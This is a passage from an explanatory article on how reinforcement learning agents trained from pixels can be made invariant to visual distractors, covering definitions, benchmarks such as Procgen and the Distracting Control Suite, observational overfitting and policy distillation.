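# Invariance to visual distractors in reinforcement learning policies trained from pixels

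## What is a visual distractor, and what does it mean for a policy to be invariant to it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, and receives a number, the reward, that is higher when it does the task well. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In reinforcement learning from pixels, the agent chooses each action from a screen or camera image, which is a grid of colour values, and isn't told where the objects are.

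Agents trained from pixels can play games and steer simulated robots well but still be brittle. A new background, a different tint of light or a camera moved slightly to one side may be enough to make an agent fail at a task it had mastered, even though the task hasn't changed. Engineers have tried to fix this by altering the training images and by adding objectives that penalise the network for reacting to irrelevant details. Some researchers also report that robustness can emerge as a by-product of training one network to imitate another. Whether it does depends a good deal on which meaning of "ignoring the background" is used.

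### States, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in its standard form. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment: in a game, where everything is and how fast it is moving. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix the odds of what comes next. The agent tries to maximise the return,

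$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

which is the sum of the rewards $r$ from time $t$ onwards, with later ones discounted. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

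A pixel-based policy is a neural network that maps an image $o$ to a probability for each action. The first part of the network, the encoder $\phi$, turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, the representation $z = \phi(o)$. The remaining layers, the policy head $g$, turn $z$ into action probabilities, so that $\pi(\cdot \mid o) = g(\phi(o))$. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, while the encoder used for simulated robots in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) outputs 50. Since a single frame cannot show which way a ball is flying, programmers often use a stack of the last few frames as $o$.

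### One state, many images

A visual distractor is anything in an image that can change without changing which action is best. *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rendering function $f$ that turns a state $s$ into an image $f(s)$. Many rendering functions can serve the same environment, and its rewards, transition probabilities and starting states do not depend on which one is used. So if $f$ and $\tilde f$ are two renderings, the same action is best for both $f(s)$ and $\tilde f(s)$, and whatever differs between the two images is a distractor.

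Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a toy game in which an agent steps left or right to pick up a coin. The state consists of the positions of the agent and the coin. The function $f$ determines whether the background is red or cyan.

They also require $f$ to be one-to-one, meaning that no two states may produce the same image. This is a real restriction. A background that swallowed up the coin would violate it, and the agent's trouble would then be missing information, which no amount of invariance can supply. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, make the same demand, that each image determine its state, but they allow the distractor a life of its own. Their full state is a pair $(s, e)$, with $e$ for the irrelevant part, and it evolves as

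$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(e' \mid e).$$

A video playing behind a robot fits this description because the next frame depends on the current frame and not on the robot's actions. A single fixed $f$ cannot express that, since the same robot pose appears in front of many different frames.

Part of an image can be irrelevant to the best action and still carry information about the state. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by letting the irrelevant part depend on the state too. They trained agents on 47 levels of the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog (a level is one fixed variant of an environment), with reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could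 still reach the training target of 5,000 reward. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, against a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The gain looks real, but it leaves the agents far below their training score. The scoreboard was probably one of several false cues, since the maps also highlighted clouds and textures.

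Other definitions start from the image. *MaDi* (2023) defines a pixel as a distraction if changing its value never changes the optimal policy or its values. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. In a game about a coin, repainting any one of the coin's many pixels leaves the coin recognisable, so each pixel would count as a distraction on its own, even though the coin as a whole is essential to the game.

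A moved camera causes the opposite difficulty. It fits the rendering-function account as long as everything relevant stays in view, but a policy can "ignore" it only in a loose sense. At the hardest setting in Stone and colleagues' benchmark, the camera can roll by up to 90 degrees. The policy can't handle this by skipping a region of the image, and has to work out from the image how the camera is tilted and correct for it.

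What counts as a distractor also depends on the task. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) gives the example of people walking beside the road while a self-driving car changes lanes. They are irrelevant to the lane change unless one of them steps off the kerb.

### Distractors in training and distractors at test time

The term "robustness to distractors" refers to two different problems. In the first, the agent trains in front of moving videos and is tested with the same kind of videos. The difficulty is learning the task at all, because the agent must use reward to work out which parts of the image matter when most of it is noise. In the second, the agent trains on clean images, or on a limited set of appearances, and meets unfamiliar ones only after training. It may have learned the task well and still fail, because nothing in training penalised it for relying on the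 background. Performance on unseen levels or appearances without further training is called zero-shot generalisation.

Luo and colleagues argue that research has confused filtering out noise during training with generalising to new noise. They examined behavioural metrics, which measure the distance between states by the rewards and futures they lead to, not by how they look. Most earlier studies of these methods trained agents with one set of greyscale videos in the background, tested them with another, and took the score as evidence of noise filtering. But a low score could mean either that the agent never learned the task amid the noise, or that it learned the task but could not transfer to the new videos.

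Performance on the distractors seen in training and performance on new ones can move in opposite directions. When Stone and colleagues trained agents with more background videos, scores on those videos fell, while scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off. The added variety made learning harder but improved generalization, so the training scores alone would have made the extra videos look harmful.

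Methods differ in which problem they address. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) note that several earlier methods for discarding irrelevant detail need to see distractions during training or adapt at test time. They set a stricter condition for their own agents, which train on clean images and do not adapt. Xie and colleagues use an intermediate setting, in which agents train on a subset of the possible renderings and are scored on their average performance over all of them, including those seen in training. They use 500 levels of Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so an unseen level is partly a new situation, and the score measures more than invariance to distractors.

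### Invariance in the encoder and in the policy

"The agent ignores the background" can be a statement about the encoder's output or about the agent's actions. Take any state $s$ and any two renderings $f$ and $\tilde f$. The encoder produces an invariant representation, to within $\delta$, if

$$\|\phi(f(s)) - \phi(\tilde f(s))\| \le \delta .$$

The policy is invariant, to within $\xi$, if

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid f(s)),\ \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde f(s))\big) \le \xi ,$$

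where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Xie and colleagues call a policy $\mathcal R$-robust when $\mathcal R$ is the smallest $\xi$ that works for all states and all renderings, and a bound on performance under unseen renderings builds on this quantity. It is a worst-case measure. One odd frame in which the policy changes its action completely puts $\mathcal R$ near 1, however steady the policy is everywhere else.

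An invariant representation implies an invariant policy provided that the policy head is Lipschitz, which means that there is a constant $L$ such that moving the representation by a distance $d$ moves the action probabilities by at most $L \cdot d$. Write $z = \phi(f(s))$ and $z' = \phi(\tilde f(s))$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(g(z), g(z')\big) \le L\,\|z - z'\| \le L\delta ,$$

so the policy is invariant to within $\xi = L\delta$. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, take the same step for policies that output a continuous action, such as a motor force, in place of probabilities. They conclude that the distance between clean and distracted representations is the most important thing to reduce.

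The strength of this implication depends on $L$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, the action probabilities can shift by at most 0.05 in total variation. With $L = 200$ the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. $\delta$ also has no natural scale. Dividing every encoder output by 1,000 and multiplying the weights applied to them by 1,000 shrinks $\delta$ a thousandfold without changing how the policy acts.

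A measure that Luo and colleagues call the denoising factor gets round the problem of scale by comparing two distances in the same representation. Let Pos be the average distance between the representations of one state under different distractors, and Neg the average distance between images drawn independently from the agent's experience. The factor is

$$\frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}} ,$$

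which is 1 for an encoder that removes the distractor entirely while keeping states apart, and 0 for one in which a new background moves the representation as far as a new situation does. The comparison with Neg matters for another reason as well. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image satisfies the definition of invariance with $\delta = 0$ and is useless. For perfect denoising Luo and colleagues therefore ask for two things at once, that images of the same state share a representation and that images of different states do not.

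A policy can be invariant even if its encoder is not. A policy that moves right with probability 1 whatever it sees has $\xi = 0$, though its encoder may still represent the background. That policy is a poor one, but a good policy can also ignore distractors that its encoder represents. Suppose the encoder in the coin game outputs two numbers, the direction of the coin and the hue of the background, and the head puts zero weight on the hue. Changing the background colour then changes the representation without affecting the actions. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) also target the policy rather than the encoder in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. During training they add random noise to the encoder's output, along the directions in which it varies most, so that the policy learns to tolerate shifts there. They state explicitly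 that an invariant encoder is not the goal.

Zelezetsky and colleagues define success by return instead. Their visual generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the expected return under the training appearance and under the test appearance, and a policy generalises visually when the gap is smaller than some small $\varepsilon$. A policy with $\xi = 0$ has no gap, since it takes the same actions with the same probabilities in the same states. But a policy with no gap need not be invariant. If two routes round an obstacle are equally short, a change of background could switch the agent from one to the other without changing its return. A policy that always moves right also meets the definition, because its return is equally low under any background, so the gap means little unless the return is reported with it.

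### Measuring a change in action probabilities

The other common measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For action probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree and has no upper limit. Training losses use it often.

A policy in the coin game chooses between two actions, left and right. If changing the background from red to cyan moves their probabilities from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(0.01, 0.99)$, the KL divergence between the two distributions is $0.98 \times \ln 99 \approx 4.5$. If the probabilities move from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$, it is $0.2 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.08$.

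| Probabilities before and after | KL divergence | Total variation | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99) | 4.5 | 0.98 | flips |
| (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.2 | flips |
| (0.99, 0.01) to (1, 0) | infinite | 0.01 | stays |

A small KL divergence does not show that behaviour is unchanged. In the middle row the divergence is more than fifty times smaller than in the top row, yet the most probable action has flipped in both. The effect on behaviour depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it samples them from the probabilities, the new background may change as few as one action in five. If it always takes the most probable action, as in some evaluations, it now walks the wrong way every time.

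A large divergence does not show that behaviour has changed, either. In the bottom row, one action's probability falls from 1 per cent to zero. This hardly matters in most games, but the divergence is infinite because $Q$ gives zero probability to an action that $P$ allows. Swapping the two distributions reduces it to 0.01. Total variation is the same in either order.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the reverse is not true. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For the middle row, this bound is 0.201, close to the true value of 0.2. If an agent samples its actions, a KL divergence very near zero therefore means that the distractor barely changes how likely it is to take each action. If the agent always takes the most probable action, the distractor can still change its choice when two actions are nearly tied.

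### What the training methods act on

Data augmentation alters the training images but keeps the learning target the same. Park and colleagues distinguish weak alterations, such as shifting the image by a few pixels, from strong ones, such as blending in an unrelated picture. Training the network to give the right answer for both the clean and the altered image brings its outputs for the two closer together. This constrains the policy's outputs, and it constrains the encoder only as far as those outputs require.

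An invariance objective adds the invariance requirement to the loss function. One term in Park and colleagues' method encodes a weakly and a strongly altered version of the same frame, scales both encodings to length 1 and penalises the squared distance between them. This term is meant to reduce $\delta$ directly, but only for the alterations the programmer thought of. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) takes some of its training data from recordings of a motionless scene from several viewpoints, where the underlying state is certain to be the same. It trains on these recordings with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart.

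Policy distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher policy's action probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two. In mutual distillation there is no fixed teacher. Xie and colleagues train two agents side by side, each with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}} ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises disagreement with the other agent and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

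That formula has no term for distractors. Policy invariance compares one network's outputs on two images of the same state, whereas distillation compares two networks' outputs on the same image. If distillation makes a policy invariant, it must do so indirectly, for instance because the two agents have learned to rely on different false cues and their outputs cannot match until both stop using them. Agreement alone would not be enough, because two policies can match on every image and both still run to the right whenever the background is red.

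## Do agents learn to ignore distractors from reward alone?

The ordinary reinforcement learning loss has no term for distractors. An agent trained on it learns to ignore the background only if doing so increases its reward. That depends largely on how much the images vary during training, which differs between the standard benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks vary

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2020) introduced the Procgen benchmark. Its level generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. To test generalisation, researchers train an agent on 500 fixed levels, or 200 in an easier mode that needs about an eighth of the computing power, and then evaluate it on levels from the full range.

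The Distracting Control Suite builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. Stone and colleagues kept the physics the same but played videos behind the robot, recoloured every object and moved the camera. The experimenter sets the strength of these changes on a scale from 0 to 1 and can apply each one during training, at test time or both. Each change can stay fixed for an episode or vary from frame to frame.

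Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark on the same robot tasks. The agent trains without distractors in an environment whose appearance is fixed. The tests then recolour the background, the floor and the robot, mildly or strongly, or put a natural video behind the robot. The video replaces only the sky in the easier test and the entire background in the harder one.

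A drop in test score is easier to explain on the robot benchmarks than on Procgen, where layouts change as well as images. The robot's task and physics are the same in training and test, so the drop must come from the change in the images.

### How far unprotected agents fall

Most early results come from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. Researchers usually add random cropping, a mild form of data augmentation, because SAC learns little from images without it. In Stone and colleagues' tests without distractions, SAC averaged 265 out of 1,000 alone and 836 with cropping. SAC with cropping is therefore the realistic example of an agent "unprotected" against distractors.

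Hansen and Wang trained this agent to make the figure walk. It scored 636 under mild colour changes, 400 under strong ones, 606 with a video in the sky and 56 with video across the whole background. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube onto a disc. The arm's return was 14.5 in the training scene, 7.2 with random colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. However, scores varied widely between runs, and these tests also changed the camera, lighting and textures.

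Stone and colleagues measured how strong each distraction had to be before the best agents trained on clean images lost half their score. Colour changes had to reach 0.6 on the intensity scale, and camera changes 0.2. Blending in a new background at less than 10 per cent opacity was enough, whether the background moved or stood still.

They also trained agents with all three distractions present from the start. At the "easy" setting, with four background videos and small changes of colour and camera, the average score of SAC with cropping fell from 836 to 270 when the distractions moved and to 182 when they were fixed within each episode. The distractions lowered the score more together than their separate effects would suggest. With moving distractions, the agent kept 72 per cent of its clean score under camera changes alone, 80 per cent under colour changes and 75 per cent under background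 videos. Multiplying these predicts that it would keep 43 per cent under all three, but it kept 32. At the "medium" setting with moving distractions, the agents scored barely higher than one whose camera pointed away from the robot.

Newer agents are still fragile. In 2026, Park and colleagues trained three recent agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of distraction at several strengths. On six control-suite tasks, DrQ-v2 averaged 626, TD-MPC2 599 and DreamerV3 635, compared with 778 for the researchers' own method, which they designed to resist distractions. These averages mix mild and severe distractions, so they can't be compared with the score of 56 from the older tests. On four tasks for a simulated robot arm, DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 averaged 41, 40 and 64, compared with 132 for the resistant method. TD-MPC2's average of 40 comes from a minority of successes,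 as the middle half of its scores averaged only 1.7.

The most recent plain figures for Procgen come from *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), which compared trained agents with random play on the same unseen levels. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small, on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number.

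| Game | Random play | Actions sampled from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, five of the eight agents clearly beat random play. In Heist, where the agent must collect keys to open locks, the trained agent did no better than chance. Training it longer, for 25 million steps, raised its return on the 200 training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play on those levels, but did not change its return on unseen levels.

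The way an agent picks its actions matters as much here as it did in the coin game. In Miner, the same network scored five times the random level when it sampled its actions and about half the random level when it always took the most probable one. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on unseen levels. All eleven sample the actions of such agents, nine of them without an explicit setting at the point where the test runs. Published Procgen scores therefore usually describe the sampled policy.

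### Why relying on the background can pay

A policy that relies on an unchanging background can earn as much reward in training as one that ignores it. When the set of levels is fixed, the background may even help, as in Sonic, where the clouds and the timer predicted progress. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, in which the agent fits irrelevant properties of the images even though the underlying task is the same on every level. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this differs from coping with changed rules. Since all the levels of a game share the same rules, a policy that plays them all well can exist, but many other policies fit the training levels equally well, and training may find one of those instead.

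A small example shows why it tends to. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the right action is also $s$. On level $i$, the image contains $s$ itself and a decorative part $s\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is a vector of length 1 that belongs to that level. A linear policy then outputs

$$a = w s + v \cdot (s\,u_i) = (w + v \cdot u_i)\, s ,$$

which is right on level $i$ whenever $w + v \cdot u_i = 1$. The policy with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$ ignores the decoration. But $w = 0$ with $v \cdot u_i = 1$ works just as well in training, and it relies on nothing else.

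Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends up between the two. An error on level $i$ increases $w$ and the part of $v$ along $u_i$ by the same amount. If the vectors $u_i$ are at right angles, all $n$ training levels contribute to $w$, but only level $i$ contributes to the part of $v$ along $u_i$. Training then stops with zero error at $w = n/(n+1)$ and $v \cdot u_i = 1/(n+1)$. On a new level, whose decoration points in a direction not seen in training, the policy outputs only $n/(n+1)$ of the right action. That is half after training on one level, 90 per cent after nine and 99 per cent after 99.

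Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which a linear policy steers a linear system to minimize a quadratic cost. By default, their policy received 100 useful numbers and 1,000 decorative ones. They proved for the one-step case that gradient descent cannot remove the decorative component, so some gap between training and test performance must remain. In experiments with many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, while the state behind it may be a handful of numbers, so a pixel-based policy starts at a disadvantage. Deep networks aren't linear, and reward is a much noisier signal than a squared error, so these results don't predict the size of the gap in a real game.

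An agent can score well in training and still fail to generalize. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

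### What the value function adds

Many of these agents combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates the value function. The actor learns from the critic's estimates which actions turned out better than expected. The two often share one encoder to save computation, so the representation the actor uses also contains the information the critic uses to estimate value.

The critic needs different information from the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an assembly line on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. The actor only has to detect whether the current part is faulty. The critic has to predict all future reward, which depends on how many parts are still to come. That number varies by level, so identifying the level helps the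 critic. An actor that shares this information may use it as a shortcut, for example by learning that three objects on the line indicate level 1 and that the triangle is the faulty part in level 1.

Garcin and colleagues measured level-specific information on Procgen as the mutual information $I(Z;L)$, the amount by which seeing the representation $Z$ reduces uncertainty about which training level $L$ the agent is on. When they gave the actor and the critic separate encoders, the actor's encoder held 20 per cent less information about the level than the shared one had, and the critic's held 35 per cent more. Separate encoders have more parameters, which could by itself explain a better score, so they also enlarged the shared network. The separate version still did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

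They also proved an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference in expected return between the training levels and all levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)} ,$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's representation, $|L|$ the number of training levels and $D$ a constant at least twice the largest possible value. If the actor's encoder held no information about the level, there would be no gap. A cut of 20 per cent is far from that, and because of the square root it lowers the limit by only about 11 per cent. With the information unchanged, four times as many levels would halve it.

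$I(Z;L)$ captures task-relevant differences between levels as well as distractors. An encoder can identify a level by its irrelevant wallpaper or by the position of a wall that the agent has to jump over. In the assembly-line example, even an ideal actor reveals something about the level, because some levels have more faulty parts than others.

Value information doesn't always harm the actor. Phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, trains the actor's encoder to predict values, and it generalises better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied batches of data it uses for that step, which favour value information that holds across levels. The critic also continues to influence the actor when their encoders are separate. The separate actor's encoder held 37 per cent more information about value than the shared one, because the critic's estimates had steered the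 agent towards situations whose images contained more of it, not because the actor had become better at extracting it.

### What happens with more levels

In the example with decorative vectors, adding levels shrinks the error even though nobody tells the policy what is decorative. Something similar happens in games. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on small sets overfitted strongly in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The usual choice of 500 levels therefore tests how well agents generalise from few levels, and it was picked because generalisation is only beginning to appear at that number.

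In many games, once the training set passed a certain number of levels, adding more also raised the agents' scores on the training levels themselves. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mixture of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones.

Better scores on new levels could come from ignoring the background or from handling new layouts. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined the network's internal activity to see what it responded to. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin, and trained two networks for each number of training levels. They extracted eight features, or patterns of activity in a middle layer, from each network. Two researchers then judged whether each feature responded consistently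 to one kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. A feature that responded to scenery counted against the network. The table averages the results over both networks and both judges.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
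| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

With 100 training levels, the features centred on irrelevant background objects. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left and was using the background to track its progress. With 10,000 levels or more, most features responded to things such as coins, enemies and obstacles.

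From this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that meaningful features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. They call it "highly unproven", and the scoring was rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features meaningful and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value estimates, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain the whole rise from about 15 to about 85 per cent.

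The words "at a given level of abstraction" matter for distractors because CoinRun varies the positions of objects but draws everything from a small stock of artwork. Hilton and colleagues found meaningful features only in the layer that deals with whole objects, while the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular combinations of colours. Their main agent, which failed only about one level in 200, once mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one step. This did not harm the agent's behaviour. But there is little reason to expect an agent that recognises a coin by a few coloured pixels to ignore a new kind of background, even though it has learned to ignore the ones in its game.

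### Predicting reward and the next state

An agent can get more out of its reward by learning to predict it. Manan Tomar and colleagues, in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, added two small networks to SAC and no data augmentation. One predicts the next representation from the present one and the action. The other predicts the reward from that prediction. With $z_t$ for the representation at time $t$, $\hat P$ for the predicted next representation and $\hat R$ for the predicted reward, the extra loss is

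$$\big\| z_{t+1} - \hat P(z_t, a_t) \big\|^2 + \big( r_t - \hat R(\hat P(z_t, a_t)) \big)^2 .$$

Tomar and colleagues trained this agent on six control-suite tasks, with and without driving videos in the background. The videos changed its scores only slightly, and it outscored plain SAC in both cases. They took this as a sign that the representation had become invariant to the background, but they inferred it from scores and did not compare the agent's representations of the same robot pose in front of two different videos.

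The formula suggests how the two terms could produce invariance together. The easiest way to make the next representation predictable is to output the same numbers for every image, which makes the first term zero. The agent collapsed into roughly this state when the researchers removed the reward term. To predict reward, the encoder must keep whatever reward depends on. Anything else it keeps raises the first term unless it is predictable from one step to the next. Encoding the video of a car journey raises this term because the next frame is hard to predict, but encoding a motionless background does not, because the next frame is the same as the last. The loss should therefore work best against distractors that move.

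The reward term was essential, while removing the transition term lowered scores only slightly. The critic already learns from reward, but its value estimates are poor early in training, and with a video in the background they were apparently too noisy to guide the encoder. Training the encoder to predict the critic's values instead of the next representation also gave worse results. Scores also fell when a single linear layer had to predict the reward from the predicted representation, probably because this tied the representation too closely to reward. A walking robot's reward may depend only on its centre of mass, but choosing the right action also requires its joint angles. An encoder trained to keep only what predicts the immediate reward can therefore lose details that the policy needs.

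All of this depends on frequent reward. In a task that pays out only at the end, the agent may see zero reward for thousands of steps, and during those steps an encoder that maps every image to the same numbers is enough to predict the reward perfectly. Tomar and colleagues warn of this collapse. In a task with rare rewards, they had to add the objective of reconstructing the robot, without its background, from the representation.

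### Larger networks and more frames

Larger image networks memorised less scenery than smaller ones when Song and colleagues showed policies only the decorative part of each observation, so that they could succeed only by memorising it. On a simple control problem, the smallest of three networks could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A somewhat larger one could memorise two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorise even two. The order is reversed for generalisation in CoinRun, where the largest network does best and the smallest does worst. Some property of the larger designs, perhaps their residual connections, which let signals skip layers, seems to make training less likely to produce memorisation.

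Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks helped across Procgen as well. They made one design two and four times as wide, and each increase sped up learning and raised scores on unseen levels. But larger networks don't always generalize better. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them borrowed from image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored at least 9 out of 10 in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels, so with this few training levels, no choice of network came close to closing the gap. Versions of one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels, no better than a game-playing network with under a million parameters.

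Jesson and Jiang (2024) achieved the largest gain from architecture on Procgen in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. They modified VSOP, an algorithm that explores by randomly switching off parts of its network, to take the last 16 frames as input instead of one. They also doubled the number of filters in each layer and used three-dimensional convolutions, which detect patterns across time as well as across the image. The optimality gap, the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.36 on unseen levels.

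It is unclear how much of this has to do with distractors. Jesson and Jiang added frames to supply information that a single image lacks, which is a different problem from ignoring irrelevant information. They measured return on unseen levels, which also rises if an agent plays better on all levels. In the largest model, they changed the number of frames, the number of filters, the batch size and the learning rate together, so the separate effects are unknown.

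The benefits also did not transfer to PPO, which did no better overall with eight frames and three-dimensional convolutions, and did worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO explores too little and keeps collecting nearly identical experiences, which a larger network is more likely to memorise. If they are right, a better network helps only when the agent's experience is varied enough.

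### The conditions behind the successes

In all of these successes, the irrelevant part of the image varied during training. Procgen agents saw hundreds or thousands of levels, and Tomar and colleagues' agent saw moving videos. A policy that ignores the background and one that relies on it earn different rewards only when the background varies. Agents on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark train without this variation, so reward doesn't distinguish the two policies. A larger network or a longer training run doesn't change that, as the results on Heist show.

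The test distractors also came from the same sources as the training distractors. The unseen levels used the same generator and stock of artwork, and the unseen videos showed more car journeys. These results therefore show that an agent can interpolate between backgrounds it has seen, but not that it can ignore any background.

The agents also had plenty of reward to learn from. Tomar and colleagues' tasks gave reward at nearly every step. CoinRun gives reward only for collecting the coin, but Hilton and colleagues trained their agents on it for about 2 billion steps.

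Training with varied distractors doesn't guarantee that agents learn to ignore them. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained with changing colours were hardly more robust to them than agents trained on clean images. Training with changing backgrounds helped more, but performance on unseen videos still plateaued. Their agents trained on at most 60 videos, while the CoinRun agents needed several thousand levels before most of their features stopped varying with the scenery.

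## Can a policy copied into a fresh network ignore more than its teacher?

When researchers copy a policy that has learned to use the background into a new network, the copy may depend on the background less. It sometimes scores higher than the original on unseen levels, even though it trains on no new levels and receives no reward. Only some of the proposed explanations imply that the copy has learned to ignore anything.

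### How the copying works

First, an agent, the teacher, learns the task by reinforcement learning on the training levels, and the researchers freeze its weights. They then collect a set $D$ of images, usually by letting the teacher play the training levels and recording what it sees. For each image they store the teacher's action probabilities. Finally, they take a student network with fresh random weights and adjust it by gradient descent until its probabilities on those images match the stored ones. In place of the usual KL divergence, the loss can be the squared difference,

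$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{o \in D} \big\|\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o) - \pi_T(\cdot \mid o)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The student can be smaller than the teacher, the same size or larger.

In distillation, the teacher can supply action probabilities for any image, including one it would never reach in its own play. Behaviour cloning, a closely related method, trains the student only on the actions recorded in the data, whoever took them.

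The loss constrains the student only on the images in $D$. A student that fits the loss perfectly acts exactly like its teacher on those images, so it can't do better there. On any other image, its actions depend on its own architecture, initial weights and training, so it may do better or worse than the teacher.

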